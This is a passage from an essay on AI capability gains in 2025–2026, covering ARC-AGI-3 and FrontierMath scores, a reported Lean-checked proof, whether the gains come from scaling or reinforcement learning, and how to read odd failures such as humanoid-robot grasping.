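ARC Prize had also said in advance that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, so it did not change its standard when it declined to call Astra AGI. The games are deterministic and have definite goals, unlike most of life. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can produce new ideas instead of applying known ones.

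### Mathematics

The rise in mathematics has been just as steep. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's score as 98 per cent. Epoch corrected the set in June 2026, leaving 43 problems, so the two scores come from different versions of the test, but the correction could not plausibly account for the difference.

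Then in November there were reports of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes had given as an example of an unsolved problem. In *AI #196*, Zvi credits the proof to Levent Alpöge and Claude, and says Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It is unclear how much of the work was Alpöge's.

If the proof holds up, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can't get far beyond existing human knowledge. It doesn't contradict Marcus's point about test-time compute, since mathematics is the field where verification is easiest. A model can try a thousand proofs and learn from the ones a checker accepts. That method doesn't work for questions such as whether a peace treaty will last, because no program can check the answer.

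### Why these gains do not isolate scale

Between 2022 and 2026, developers changed almost everything at once. OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and learns to favor the kinds of attempts that succeed. OpenAI doesn't say how much each of the three contributed. Companies also publish little about the size or architecture of their best models, so an outsider can't tell whether Astra is a much larger transformer, a hybrid, or something else.

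Comparing reasoning models with the rest is a rough way to separate the causes. Epoch AI finds that its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Ordinary scaling could account for more or less than 6 of the 14 points, because non-reasoning models have also benefited from better data and methods, and companies have put less effort into them since 2024. If companies had spent their whole budgets on pre-training, these models might have improved faster.

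The timing also matches only loosely. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024 and says it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. But OpenAI released the first of these in September, five months later. Either the estimated date is imprecise or something else started the acceleration.

The adoption of reinforcement learning does not show that pre-training had stopped working. A company that can get twice the improvement by spending its next hundred million dollars on reinforcement learning instead of pre-training will do so, even if pre-training is still improving models exactly as the scaling laws predict. Once the easy gains from reinforcement learning are gone, pre-training may become the better investment again.

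Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. This may prove a better measure because base models have completed pre-training but not reinforcement learning, so it would separate the effects of pre-training from those of later stages. It would still combine the effects of size, data and architecture.

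ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra built a route planner, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Good tools can make up for a small model. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to a small open-source language model from Tufa Labs that played by writing and running code. By December, Tufa Labs had won the whole ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, though that is a different test. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the contest's paper prize, gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code, which is another form of recall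 by content.

### Whether all of this counts as scaling

Advocates of capacity can reasonably reply that reinforcement learning uses compute to generate experience and learn from it, and that reasoning uses compute to search for an answer. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) named these two methods, learning and search. On this reading, the move from pre-training to reinforcement learning was a move from one way of using more compute to another, and the essay has the best record of any forecast in this debate.

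The reply is right about Sutton, and it answers critics who treat every new method as a defeat for scaling. It is a weaker defence of people who thought that larger models and more text would be enough. Marcus was attacking that claim, though Altman, de Freitas and Musk did not all make it, and developers did not reach Astra by those means alone.

The reply can also make the capacity view untestable. Any successful AI system will use a lot of computation, so if every effective use of compute counts as scaling, no result could count against the view. To test it, its supporters have to say in advance which methods they would scale and what they expect to happen.

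On ARC-AGI-3, the adapter scored far higher than the harness while using fewer tokens. If compute alone determined the scores, the harness should have scored higher. The ARC-AGI-2 contest also suggests that compute is not the only factor, since ideas about training and search improved the results of systems that could not use the largest models.

However, reinforcement learning changes how a network's parameters get their values, and a harness changes what the network sees. Neither requires a new architecture, so neither case supports the strong structure view. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from factors that the original debate over size and architecture left out.

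### How to read odd failures

Critics often respond to high scores by listing absurd mistakes, such as Grok's imaginary earthquake. They infer that a system can't really be intelligent if it makes mistakes no child would make.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject this inference. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. Like Kelly, they think intelligence has no single scale. A system designed very differently from us should have different strengths and weaknesses, and some of its failures will look ridiculous to us.

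One of their examples is an image classifier that recognises thousands of objects but makes mistakes when someone changes a picture in ways no human can see. Other researchers found that such classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Humans also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that we lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn that one excellent result, such as a high score on an IQ test, doesn't show that a system has broad abilities. By the same reasoning, a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence only about short games with fixed rules.

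Their argument also suggests a smaller role for architecture than the structure view does. A network's design might determine which mistakes it makes without limiting how much it can do overall. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves think people will probably keep some advantages as long as machines have a different architecture. Enough of these advantages would keep such machines short of superintelligence, even if each one seemed minor.

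A failure is better evidence of a limit to scaling if it covers a whole family of tasks and persists in better models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October the success rate of the company's own research agents rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But the agents' ability was uneven. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Because the average doubled in seven months, the tasks that agents fail at now are a poor guide to where the limits are.

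In a new robotics test, nine language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra could play a toy piano, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine. All nine had trouble grasping things. When they managed to lift a box onto a shelf, they pressed it between the robot's palms without closing its fingers.

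The fault may lie in the connection between the model and the robot, though a supporter of the structure view could point out that the failure affects models from three companies and persisted despite a large improvement in the overall score. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, researchers changed only the control software, so that the model could adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. The model had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the old controls and in all ten with the new ones. The typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. Researchers should test the same models with better control of the robot's fingers before treating the laundry failure as a limit of language models.
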